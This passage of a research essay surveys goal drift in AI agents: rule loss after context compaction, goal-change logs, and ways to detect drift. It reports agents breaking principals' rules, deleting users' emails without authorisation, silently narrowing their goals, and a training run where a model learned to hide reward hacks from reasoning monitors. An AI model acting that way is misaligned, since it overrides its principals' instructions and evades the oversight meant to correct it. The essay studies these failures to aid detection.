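Each episode began with a rule, continued with routine work and ended with a request that the agent could fulfil only by breaking the rule. In some episodes, a summary replaced the earlier text before the final request. A program then checked the agent's last action, for example by looking at the address on an email. Chen ran nine tasks three times with seven models in each of seven conditions, or 1,323 episodes in all. Four of the conditions show the effect of compaction:

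| Condition | Episodes in which the agent broke the rule |
|---|---|
| No rule given | 47% |
| Rule in full view | 0% |
| Rule given, then history compacted | 30% |
| History compacted, but rule pinned outside the summary | 0% |

The 30% is an average across models whose rates varied widely. After compaction, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.5 each broke the rule in 59% of episodes, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 4%, and GLM-5.1 in none.

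Chen also had a language model judge whether each summary still contained the rule. Agents never broke the rule when the summary contained it, but broke it 38% of the time when the summary did not. These figures include episodes in which Chen had deliberately made the summary more likely to omit the rule, but the difference does not depend on how the rule disappeared. In one check, GLM-5.1 broke the rule 60% of the time with a summary that omitted it, and never with the same summary after Chen restored the rule. GLM-5.1 also obeyed the rule in a long history without compaction, so length alone did not cause the violations.

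When one model wrote the summary and another acted on it, the choice of summariser strongly affected how often the agent broke the rule. Each agent broke it in 7% to 13% of episodes when GLM-5.1 wrote the summary. With DeepSeek's summaries, the rate was 33% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 53% for GLM-5.1 and 93% for DeepSeek itself. GLM-5.1 therefore looked safe in the main experiment largely because it wrote good summaries for itself. The acting model also mattered, since Claude broke the rule far less often than DeepSeek when both used DeepSeek's summaries.

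Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules that only the organisation could supply, such as a spending limit, and by 6 points for general safety rules, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. Models often follow general safety rules without being instructed to. A principal's particular wishes are therefore most at risk, because the model can learn them only from the principal.

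A summary that leaves out a rule has the same effect on the agent's goals as a retraction. The agent's requirements were "handle this email" and "send nothing outside the company", and only the first is left. The revision is implicit, because no agent decided to drop the second requirement and no step recorded its removal. It also differs from usual goal drift, because the task stays the same while a limit on how to do it disappears.

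### When the summary changes the task

A summary can also change the task. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest which emails a user should delete, and told it not to act until the user said so. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, it received a message that prompted it to continue but didn't authorise any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 of those sessions.

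The summary had kept the user's condition in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had lost the condition (37%).

In one session, the summary also described the task as deleting promotional emails and spam, when the user had asked only for suggestions. The two goals sound similar, but the new one permits much more. This kind of error may explain why repeating the user's condition after compaction reduced deletions to 13 sessions but did not eliminate them. The repetition restored the rule, but the summary could still describe the wrong task.

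Wang and colleagues then inserted 15 instructions into long conversations and found that the summaries kept only 17% of them on average. Marking an instruction as important helped, but the summaries still dropped most of them. Many of these conversations were made by joining shorter ones on similar topics, rather than taken from ordinary working sessions. In 126 cases where the instructions came from real programming tasks, the best summariser kept 28.6%.

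### Repeated summaries on long tasks

Few of these tests used the strongest models of their time on long tasks that need many summaries. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) did so in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, using Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex. On one benchmark, the agents could run a program but not see its source code, and had to rebuild it. They had three rules to follow: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write an original program.

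In Salle and colleagues' study, an average of 0.92 of the three rules were missing after the first summary, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth, even though the summarising instructions asked for constraints that should persist. Each summary drew on the previous one, so a lost rule was seldom restored. Chen found the same trend in behaviour, with violations rising from 0% to 78% over four rounds of compaction. Salle and colleagues' averages combine models that differ widely. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 lacked an average of 0.51 rules, compared with 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex, and the models that lost more rules may also have produced more of the late summaries.

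The agents retained their main task much better than the rules. They could reread their own files to see what they were building, but the rules existed only in the text that the summary replaced. The researchers found a similar difference in 44 real coding sessions with 269 user instructions. The next summary lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone.

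Losing a rule did not necessarily lead an agent to break it. Some agents cheated on the rebuilding task, but they started before the first compaction, so losing a rule could not have been the original cause. Salle and colleagues suggest that an agent already breaking a rule might be less likely to include it in a summary. Chen's episodes always ended with a request to do the forbidden thing. This is a good way to test whether losing a rule matters, but the resulting violation rate is a poor estimate of how often agents break rules in ordinary work.

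None of these experiments tested the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The older models differed from one another, so it is risky to assume that their rates apply to the newer ones.

### Pinning the rule

Chen's remedy was to pin the rule by keeping an exact copy outside the summary and adding it back after every compaction. This eliminated violations in the main experiment and added only about 47 tokens. It also did not make the agents overcautious. In a separate test with requests that the rules allowed, agents with a pinned rule completed 99% of the requests, compared with 90% for agents that had the rule in an ordinary, uncompacted history.

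Wang and colleagues automated the first step. A small language model read each user message, picked out any lasting instructions and stored them in a separate list. The list kept more than 90% of the instructions. With it, agents choosing between two actions picked the one that followed the instruction 93% to 96% of the time, up from about 54%, which is barely better than guessing.

Pinning works only for rules that someone can state and quote, and an agent can still ignore a rule it can see. Pinning also protects an instruction's wording but not its purpose, so its implications for goal records are limited.

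### Other uses of "goal drift"

Two further studies use the term for different failures. Shen and colleagues apply it to a temporary subgoal that dominates the overall task. Their supervisor agent learned when to intervene by trying several interventions at the same point in a task. They scored each point by comparing the average result after each intervention with the average result without one, then averaging the absolute differences. For example, if an agent succeeds 50% of the time without help, and two interventions change this to 80% and 20%, the point scores 0.3.

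This score measures how much an intervention could change the outcome, for better or worse. It does not measure how often the agents drifted, because an agent that is still pursuing its goal but is easy to distract can score as high as one that has drifted.

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of drift. In commitment drift, the intention disappears from the text the agent is working from. In binding drift, the agent still has the intention but attaches it to the wrong object. For example, an agent controlling a submarine might still intend to inspect a mine but go to the wrong one.

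Arjmandi tested agents on interactive puzzle games. Ordinary software kept a list of the agent's commitments, and another component linked each goal to its object. Switching off the list raised the rate at which the agent abandoned its plan from 0.00 to 1.00, while errors in linking goals to objects (binding errors) stayed at zero. Switching off the links changed neither rate, because other parts of the software still prevented binding errors.

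The distinction is useful because the two failures need different repairs, but the experiment gives it little support. The jump to 1.00 comes from one game and two usable runs. The software calculated it by comparing the agent's actions with the plan that the complete system would have followed. The agent without the list never saw this plan, so it could hardly have followed it. No agent completed a level in any of the 52 runs, so the study can't show whether keeping commitments helps an agent succeed.

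### From single changes to chains

These experiments show that agents can depart from a goal under pressure, continue a departure that another agent began, and break rules that were omitted from a summary. None of the experiments records an agent's goal before and after each of a series of explicit changes, so they do not show whether changes that each look reasonable together produce a goal the principal would reject.

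*EAIR* (2026) traces how uncertain information turns into a false claim as it passes between agents in a simulated company. At the first handoff, 137 of 146 summaries omitted a manager's expression of uncertainty. The error about the status of a decision most often first appeared in a customer database that allowed only four possible values. This restriction resembles a class hierarchy that offers an agent only a few substitute goals. However, the agents' information about a deal changed while their task stayed the same.

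*SEABench* (2026) compares agents before and after they make several updates to themselves, which can reveal a change without showing which update caused it. In other studies, the user changes the goal. *DynaRev* (2026) breaks a web task into separate requirements and has the user add or replace them as the agent works. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) finds that agents do worse after such edits than in conversations of the same length without them. These studies test whether an agent can adapt to its user's changes, so they do not measure drift.

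### An experiment on chains of goal changes

A direct test could simulate the flood survey. The agent would control a drone that has to find stranded people, whose locations the experimenters know. Obstacles such as a failed detector, a low battery or a weak radio signal would appear one at a time. The agent could change its goal only through a tool, and to use it the agent would have to name the operation and write out the new goal.

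Two groups of people would then judge the changes. One group would see one change at a time, with the current goal, the obstacle and the new goal. The other would see the original goal, the final goal and everything that happened in between. The important cases are chains of changes in which the first group accepts every change but the second rejects the result.

Several versions of the task would help to separate the possible causes:

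| Version | What it tests |
|---|---|
| The agent sees only its current goal | How far a chain moves without a reference point |
| The agent also sees the original goal | Whether comparing the two reduces drift |
| The agent learns of every obstacle at once and changes its goal once | How much of the loss the obstacles make unavoidable |
| The agent meets harmless events instead of obstacles | Whether a long task causes drift without any need to change the goal |

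*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) uses similar controls to study how knowledge passes along a chain of agents. It compares agents that receive a message from their predecessor with an agent that keeps its full history and an agent that is told the rules directly. Letting the drone in the flood survey keep its full history would show whether drift comes from the goal changes or from the agent forgetting why it made them.

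The experimenters should vary the number of obstacles, perhaps from one to eight. If the judges accept 98% of individual changes, about 15% of chains with eight changes will contain at least one that they reject, since 0.98⁸ ≈ 0.85. Those chains are evidence only that agents make mistakes. To test whether reasonable steps add up to an unwanted goal, the experimenters should exclude those chains and check whether the second group rejects a larger share of the remaining chains as the number of changes increases.

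The experimenters would also have to check whether the drone pursues the goal it has written down. Near the end, they could leave it enough power to photograph either one flooded house or ten dry buildings. The drone should choose the dry buildings if its goal is now to photograph 60% of all buildings, and the flooded house if its goal is still to find people.

Such an experiment would need many more runs than the studies of the fund. If 5% of chains ended in an unwanted goal, ten runs would include no such chain about 60% of the time, while a hundred runs would include none less than 1% of the time. Experimenters should draw the obstacles at random from a list of faults that occur in real drones. If they picked the obstacles and their order by hand, they could almost certainly produce a bad chain, but this would only confirm that such chains are possible.

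## Whether recording goal changes makes drift easier to detect

An experiment on chains of goal changes would need an agent that logs every change. Agents doing real work could keep the same kind of log, so that someone could later find where the goal went wrong. An agent can log a goal change only if it makes the change as a distinct, named step, called an explicit goal operation. An implicit revision has no such step to log. How engineers build an agent partly determines which kind of change it makes.

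### Two places to change a goal

Cox's group described two designs for the agent that ran short of mortar. In one, the goal changes inside the planner, which breaks a task into smaller ones using methods, or recipes that an engineer wrote in advance. The engineer adds a precondition to the block-stacking method that makes the planner check the supply of mortar. If there is mortar, the planner produces a plan that uses it. Otherwise, it plans to stack the blocks without mortar. The agent needs no extra reasoning cycles to change goals, but the engineer has to build every possible goal change into the methods.

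Anyone who reads the resulting plan can see that a joint has no mortar, but can't tell from the plan alone whether the principal asked for a dry joint or the planner settled for one. An engineer could make the planner log which branch it took. But the design works just as well without the log, and in a planner with hundreds of methods, the engineer would have to add a logging line to every method that can lower the standard.

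In the other design, the planner fails, and a separate metacognitive level, which monitors the agent's reasoning, changes the goal. This takes more computation because the planner has to fail or issue a warning first and then start again with the new goal. But the same mechanism works with any planner, and the goal change is a separate item that software or a person can examine.

### The trace of a failed plan

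MIDCA, the group's software framework, runs an ordinary cycle in which the agent perceives the world, interprets what it perceives, checks whether its goals are still relevant, selects goals, plans and acts. MIDCA records the inputs and outputs of these phases in a trace. A second, metacognitive cycle uses this trace as the ordinary cycle uses its sensors.

In the group's example, the agent has to build a tower with block D at the bottom, then A, C and B. It has three goals, stable-on(A, D), stable-on(C, A) and stable-on(B, C), but only one piece of mortar. The change then happens in these steps:

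1. The agent selects all three goals. The trace lists them first as pending and then as selected.
2. The planner receives the three goals and the state of the world. It finds no plan, and the trace shows an empty output.
3. The metacognitive level compares this with an expectation that the engineers wrote, which is that planning should produce a non-empty plan for the selected goals. The missing plan counts as an anomaly.
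4. The metacognitive level adopts a goal of its own, that the agent's goals for the blocks should be achievable.
5. It makes a plan for this, which consists of the single action "transform-goal".
6. It carries out that action by generalizing two of the goals. The agent now has on(A, D), on(C, A) and stable-on(B, C).
7. In the next ordinary cycle, the agent selects the new goals and the planner finds a plan.

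An engineer who keeps the trace and the metacognitive level's own steps can recover the goals before and after the change, the operation, and the failure that prompted it. These records don't show whether the change was good. The metacognitive level required only that goals be achievable, and a goal of building a tower without mortar would also meet that requirement. The expectation in the third step gives some protection against one extreme. If the agent had retracted all its goals, the planner would have returned an empty plan, which the metacognitive level would also have treated as an anomaly.

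The trace is meant to help the agent recover from failures while it works. Someone looking for drift has to keep the trace after the task ends and know how each goal change relates to the ones before it.

### What a goal record should contain

A goal record is a log of an agent's goal changes that is meant for this purpose. The erosion in the flood survey, where the drone cut its goal from photographing every building to photographing 60% of them, could have an entry like this:

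| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal before | Photograph all 1,000 buildings |
| Goal after | Photograph any 600 of the 1,000 buildings |
| Operation | Erosion |
| Trigger | The battery has enough charge for about 600 photographs |
| Belief relied on | Pictures of 600 buildings will still show many flooded houses |
| Parent goal | Photograph every flooded house |
| Approver | None, because the drone decided alone |
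| Original goal | Find people stranded by the flood |

The name of the operation can be checked against the goals recorded in the same entry. If the agent labelled a change as erosion, the two goals should differ only in a value on a scale. If they also differ in what the drone has to photograph, either the label is wrong or the agent made a second change without recording it.

A log entry for a goal change should record the measurement that triggered it, not just a verdict. The agent that Kondrakunta and colleagues built for the marine survey reduces its resource estimate to "yes" or "no", with the threshold set at achieving 85% of its goals. A log that contained only "no" would look the same whether the agent expected to achieve 84% of them or 10%, although a principal might accept a weaker goal in only one of those cases. Their agent already stores some of the information that belongs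 in a trigger field. When it meets a new kind of problem, it treats it as high-risk and afterwards saves a case describing how badly the problem affected its goals.

The belief is the hardest field to fill in, because the drone may never have considered how many flooded houses would be among the 600. An engineer can at least write down the belief that each type of change normally depends on. Erosion, for example, normally depends on the belief that the part of the goal the agent gives up is no more valuable than the part it keeps.

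If a substitute goal stops working, the agent needs the parent goal. The original goal should be stored as an exact copy that the agent cannot edit, like the rules Chen pinned outside the summary.

### Provenance and decision points

Parts of this idea already exist in robotics. In 2021, Roberts and colleagues used the term "goal provenance", which concerns where a goal came from, in their work on networks of goal lifecycles. They demonstrated the networks on a two-armed robot that sorted items into baskets, a team of small aircraft that surveyed a region, and a simulated disaster-relief operation. The demonstrations showed that the networks could manage a robot's goals, but did not test whether anyone could use a goal's history to detect drift.

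GRIM (Goal Reasoning with Information Measures), a disaster-relief system built by Aha's group, comes closer to an inspectable decision process. In its test scenario, two vehicles had to survey an airport and two office buildings to find an important person. GRIM describes each survey with a single number, the length of the search path the vehicle has not yet covered. Before a vehicle sets out, GRIM calculates how quickly this number should fall and how slowly it may fall in the worst case. If the vehicle reaches the worst-case limit, GRIM evaluates the goal and then marks it as completed, drops it as failed, or adjusts it and continues.

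According to Aha, using one measure throughout gives GRIM clear decision points, making its decisions more transparent. An operator can see when the measure crossed the limit and what GRIM did next. The underlying data structure stores the goal, its constraints, its lifecycle stage, the chosen plan, what the agent expects from the plan, and any discrepancies. Aha's examples of what it stores do not include earlier versions of the goal or the name of anyone who approved a change.

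In tests under uncertain conditions, GRIM completed more goals than versions with some of its strategies for adjusting goals removed. These were tests of performance, so they provide no evidence about whether an operator would have noticed a goal that had drifted. The length of the remaining path can also be a misleading measure, and Aha notes that the area covered by a vehicle's sensors would be more accurate. If a vehicle flew its whole path in thick fog, the remaining length would fall to zero although the vehicle had seen nothing.

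A separate argument is that stating goals openly helps people trust machines. The introduction to *Foundations of Trusted Autonomy* suggests that goals may be easier to explain than behaviour, which can be complex. Aha cites a 2017 study by Selkowicz, Lakhmani and Chen in which an interface that displayed an agent's reasoning could increase both the operator's trust and their awareness of the situation. The awareness is useful for detecting drift, but more trust helps only if the agent deserves it. Seeing sensible reasons for a goal could make an operator less likely to question it.

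### The flood survey as a log

With invented times, the drone's log might look like this:

| Time | Operation | Goal after the change | Trigger | Belief relied on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16:00 | None (original goal) | Find people stranded by the flood | Order from the rescue service | None |
| 16:05 | Substitution | Photograph every flooded house | The drone cannot recognise people | Stranded people are in flooded houses, and rescuers will see them in the pictures |
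| 18:40 | Generalization | Photograph every building | The flood detector fails | The detector will stay broken |
| 18:45 | Erosion | Photograph any 600 buildings | The battery allows about 600 photographs | The 600 pictures will show many flooded houses |
| 18:50 | Deferral | The same, with some lanes left until last | The radio signal is weak there | The weak signal has nothing to do with the flood |

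Every line looks reasonable, and a tired controller could read the whole table without seeing a problem. Four automatic checks would do better.

**Guaranteed coverage.** This check calculates how much of the original target the drone must reach in order to meet its current goal. If the goal is to photograph any k buildings and D buildings are dry, the drone must photograph at least

max(0, k − D)

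flooded houses. With 700 dry buildings, the guarantee falls to zero when k drops to 600, so the check fires at 18:45, before the drone has skipped a single lane.

A rough count of the flooded houses would be enough for the rescue service. If it knew only that between 250 and 400 were flooded, then between 600 and 750 buildings would be dry, and the guarantee would still be zero. But the check covers only the worst case, so it would also raise the alarm for 600 buildings chosen at random, even though that survey would probably be useful.

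An alarm like this can lead to a better goal. Suppose that in each lane the houses are either all flooded or all dry. The drone could then aim to photograph 60% of the buildings in every lane. It would still take 600 pictures, but 180 of them would have to show flooded houses, and it could not report success until it had visited the lanes with the weak signal.

The check also does not test whether the substitution is sound, because it counts flooded houses, not people. If everyone had gone to the roof of a dry school, the drone could pass the check without finding anyone.

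**Lapsed beliefs.** This check extends the goal monitors of Dannenhauer and his co-workers from a single goal to a chain. When a belief in the log turns out to be false, the software marks the change that relied on it and every later one. Suppose the flood detector starts working again after the drone has taken 100 pictures. The belief behind the generalization is no longer true, so the drone reconsiders both the generalization and the erosion, which it made only because there were too many buildings to photograph. The drone still has enough power for 500 pictures, so it can go back to photographing all 300 flooded houses.

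A long chain relies on many beliefs. If each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true could be as low as 80% for four beliefs and 50% for ten, so the principal has a reason to limit how many unverified beliefs a goal may depend on. The check doesn't cover beliefs that nobody wrote down, and a real drone might easily have left the last belief out of its log.

**Cumulative change.** This check measures the distance between the current goal and the original one, or an earlier goal that the principal has approved. The drone's cut of 40 percentage points would trigger it immediately, but the check is more useful when changes are small. With cuts of 2 points and an allowed total of 10, the sixth cut would trigger it at 88% coverage, when the drone would still have to photograph at least 180 flooded houses. That minimum would not reach zero until the fifteenth cut. The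 software must keep measuring from the same starting point, because a comparison restarted after each change would never exceed 2 points.

The rescue service could ask for an alert whenever the drone has deferred something for more than an hour. That alert would come too late if the drone photographed 600 dry buildings by 19:40 and reported success. Once it had met its goal, the lanes would no longer be deferred until some later event. The log should therefore list the lanes as a separate unfinished item, and the software should check for such items both when they reach a certain age and when the drone reports success.

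### How hard the comparison is

The coverage check needed only a subtraction. A more general check tests whether the new goal entails the original one. How hard this is to determine depends on how the agent expresses its goals.

Some goals are easy to compare. The software can compare thresholds, such as 100% and 80% coverage, as numbers. If each goal is a list of facts that must all be true, and the lists contain no contradictions, one goal entails another when its list includes every fact in the other's. Class hierarchies add little work. If the hierarchy lists "stable-on" as a kind of "on", the software can match stable-on(A, D) with on(A, D) by moving up the hierarchy. These forms cover everything in the mortar experiment.

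The problem becomes harder when goals can combine facts freely with "and", "or" and "not". In the worst case, the number of steps needed by every known method grows exponentially with the number of facts. Testing every combination of 30 facts would mean checking about a billion cases, and 60 facts would mean about a billion times as many. Modern solvers often finish much sooner because they rule out large groups of cases at once, but a designer cannot count on this for every goal.

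With unrestricted statements about "every" and "some" object, no procedure is guaranteed to reach an answer in every case. A search for a proof will eventually find one if the entailment holds, but may never end if it doesn't. A designer can avoid an endless search by fixing a finite list of objects, such as the district's 1,000 buildings, or by setting a time limit and having the agent ask the principal if it has no answer by then.

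Formal methods can be too slow even when their running time grows less steeply. GRIM generates each vehicle's controller by solving a problem that takes time proportional to the square of the number of goals, so ten times as many goals take about a hundred times as long. Aha considers this intractable for large teams of robots, and GRIM reduces the work by choosing each vehicle's mission first.

A goal in ordinary English doesn't have a precise set of outcomes to compare. Another language model can judge whether "photograph 600 buildings" still serves "find people stranded by the flood", but it may make mistakes, including the same ones as the agent. A principal who wants dependable checks could add a few measurable conditions to the English description, such as a minimum number of flooded houses. The software could then check those conditions after every change with little computation.

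### Approving one step at a time

Human reviewers, whom many organisations would add, can miss the same problem as the drone if they judge each change separately. The log then contains an approval for each step, which makes the result look better authorised than it is.

The coverage check can show the controller what a change would lose when they are asked to approve it. In the flood survey, the controller would see "300 flooded houses before, possibly none after" instead of "1,000 buildings before, 600 after". Both are accurate, but only the first is likely to make the controller refuse.

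The approver field should also include what the approver saw. If the approver saw only one step, the approval should not serve as a new starting point for measuring cumulative change.

### Words that change their meaning

A goal can also drift while its wording stays the same. Suppose the drone's goal is to photograph every flooded house, and its detector counts a house as flooded when water reaches the door. A software update then raises the threshold to the windows. The drone no longer photographs houses where the water is between the door and the windows, but its stated goal has not changed, so no entry appears in the log.

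Learning can have the same effect. Aha describes an agent that explains surprises by revising its assumptions about the initial situation or its models of what other agents do. It can also learn new models of events and use them to interpret later surprises. This helps an agent that starts with a poor understanding of its surroundings, but the agent may start applying the terms in its goal to different things.

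The principal can test for such shifts by keeping a fixed set of examples. Suppose the rescue service has 50 photographs of houses, and its staff have labelled 30 as flooded. The service runs the detector on them before the mission and again after every update. If the detector finds 30 flooded houses the first time and 22 the next, the goal has narrowed even though its wording is the same. This tests only the cases in the sample, so the service would need to include borderline ones, such as a house with a flooded cellar. It would also need a set of examples for every important term, although most goals contain only a few.

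### Reasons an agent leaves out

In MIDCA, the failure to find a plan causes the goal change, so the trace contains the real cause. A language-model agent instead generates its reasons as text, which may give an incomplete or wrong account of what led to the change.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses a small training run, unconnected with any released model, in which training put pressure on the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. Terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

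If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks left unmentioned in the model's reasoning would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned hacks would have fallen from about 89 to 80. Anyone who only counted the suspicious words would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half. Someone who read the reasoning behind each solution could still have found most of the hacks, since nearly two-thirds were mentioned there at the end.

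In a similar run where the training process no longer had access to the model's reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks at about the same rate, which supports the view that the pressure caused the change. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses this result to explain why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Although the finding concerns cheating, it implies that an agent trained to produce log entries that reviewers accept may learn to write more convincing reasons without making better goal changes. It may also learn to leave questionable changes out of the log. Developers should therefore keep reviewers' opinions of the log out of the training reward, although this means losing an easy source of training data on which goal changes people approve of.

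Records of goal changes can rely less on the agent's own account. The battery level can come directly from the battery's sensor, the time from a clock, and the previous goal from the last entry. The agent would then supply only the new goal and the reason for it. A reviewer could compare the reason with the measurements and would notice, for example, if the agent cited a low battery when the battery was 90% full.

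### Logs that nobody reads

An agent that responds to more kinds of surprise will probably change its goals more often, as the simulated aircraft controller did, and add entries to its log faster. Suppose a rescue service has 50 drones and each changes its goal 40 times a day. At one minute per entry, reading a day's 2,000 entries would take more than 33 hours.

Automatic checks can reduce the number of recorded goal changes that a person has to review. If 1% of 2,000 changes are harmful, and the checks flag 90% of the harmful changes and 5% of the others, they would flag 18 of the 20 harmful changes and 99 of the 1,980 harmless ones. A person could read these 117 entries in about two hours. Only about 15% of them would be harmful, though, and a reviewer who gets used to dismissing false alarms may dismiss a real one.

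The software could make the reviewer's work easier by grouping entries by original goal. A drone that set off three alarms during one mission would appear once, with its whole chain, instead of three times among unrelated entries. The software could also list the chains with the largest loss of guaranteed coverage first. The checks in this example would still miss two harmful changes a day, so the service should occasionally read a few unflagged chains chosen at random.

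### Finding changes that nobody recorded

Checks of the log cannot examine a goal change that was never recorded. In a symbolic agent, engineers can largely prevent such gaps by storing the goal in one place and allowing only one function to alter it, with the log entry written before the change is made. They would also have to move any goal changes out of the planner's methods, since a method that substitutes a weaker goal would bypass the log.

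The same safeguard doesn't work for a language-model agent. Its developers can give it a tool for changing its goal and keep the official version in a file. But the agent acts on everything in its context and on habits from its training, so it can start pursuing something else without calling the tool. To find such implicit revisions, somebody has to look at what the agent does, what it can remember of its goal, or what happens inside the model.

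**Comparing behaviour with a baseline.** The first study of the simulated fund worked this way, and the rescue service could do something similar as the pictures arrive. About 30% of the buildings are flooded, so if the drone were choosing at random, roughly 30% of its pictures should show flooded houses. The chance that the first 12 would all show dry buildings is about

0.7¹² ≈ 0.014

or 1.4%. A run like this would alert the service after 12 pictures instead of 600, whatever the log contained. It would not reveal the cause, because the drone might have changed its goal, deferred the wrong lanes or simply started at the dry end of the district. The method also requires a good baseline, which nobody may have for an unforeseen situation.

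The principal can ask the agent from time to time to state its original goal and compare the answer with the stored copy. This takes little effort and should reveal many cases where compaction has caused the agent to lose its goal. It is best to ask before showing the agent the original again, because a reminder may correct the agent's course but also removes the evidence that it had lost its goal. But a correct answer proves little about what the agent is pursuing. Several of the models that inherited a drifting fund could identify the right goal and still failed to act on it.

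Researchers can also monitor a model's internal activity. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team now gives this kind of monitoring more weight because models may do more of their thinking without putting it into words as they improve, which would make their written reasoning less useful to a monitor. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

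The Jacobian lens is one method for reading a language model's internal activity. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces numbers called activations. A Jacobian is a table that shows how much a slight change in each input would change each output. The lens averages these tables over many positions in the text to get one table for each layer, which it uses to translate that layer's activations into words for the concepts they represent.

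Some positions produce very noisy tables, which spoil the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved lens that groups similar activations, calculates a table for each group, and combines the tables with learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly remove the groups that give poor translations. In their tests, the new lens better revealed the intermediate ideas a model used in its reasoning. They present this as an early, informal result.

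If a language model controlled the drone, a lens might show that it was representing "dry" or "easy" while it chose its next building. This could prompt a closer look, but it would not establish that the drone was seeking dry buildings, because it would also need the concept "dry" to avoid them. To identify a change of goal, researchers would have to show how the model used the concept, for instance by altering the activations and observing whether the drone chose different buildings. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be its main defence.

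A goal record makes all three methods more useful because it provides a specific goal to compare the agent's behaviour with. Without a log, the rescue service can only judge whether the drone's behaviour looks strange. If the drone's latest recorded goal is to photograph every flooded house, but it photographs only dry buildings and the log doesn't explain why, it has either made a mistake or revised its goal implicitly. The service can also use the record to accept behaviour that looks strange but follows from a change it approved.

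How much this improves detection depends on how many harmful changes the agent records. Let p be the share that it records, c the chance that the checks catch a recorded change, and b the chance that other methods catch an unrecorded one. The share of harmful changes that somebody detects is then

pc + (1 − p)b

Suppose the principal detects 90% of the harmful goal changes that the agent records (c) and 30% of those it doesn't (b). The principal then detects 90% of all harmful changes if the agent records every one, 60% if it records half, and 42% if it records a fifth. When the agent records only a fifth, raising c to 100% would add 2 percentage points, while raising b to 50% would add 16.

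For a symbolic agent with a single function for changing goals, p should be close to 1. For language-model agents, p is unknown, because the agents in the fund and compaction experiments had no tool for recording a goal change. The proposed experiment on chains of goal changes could estimate p by counting how often an agent's behaviour departs from its last recorded goal without a new log entry.
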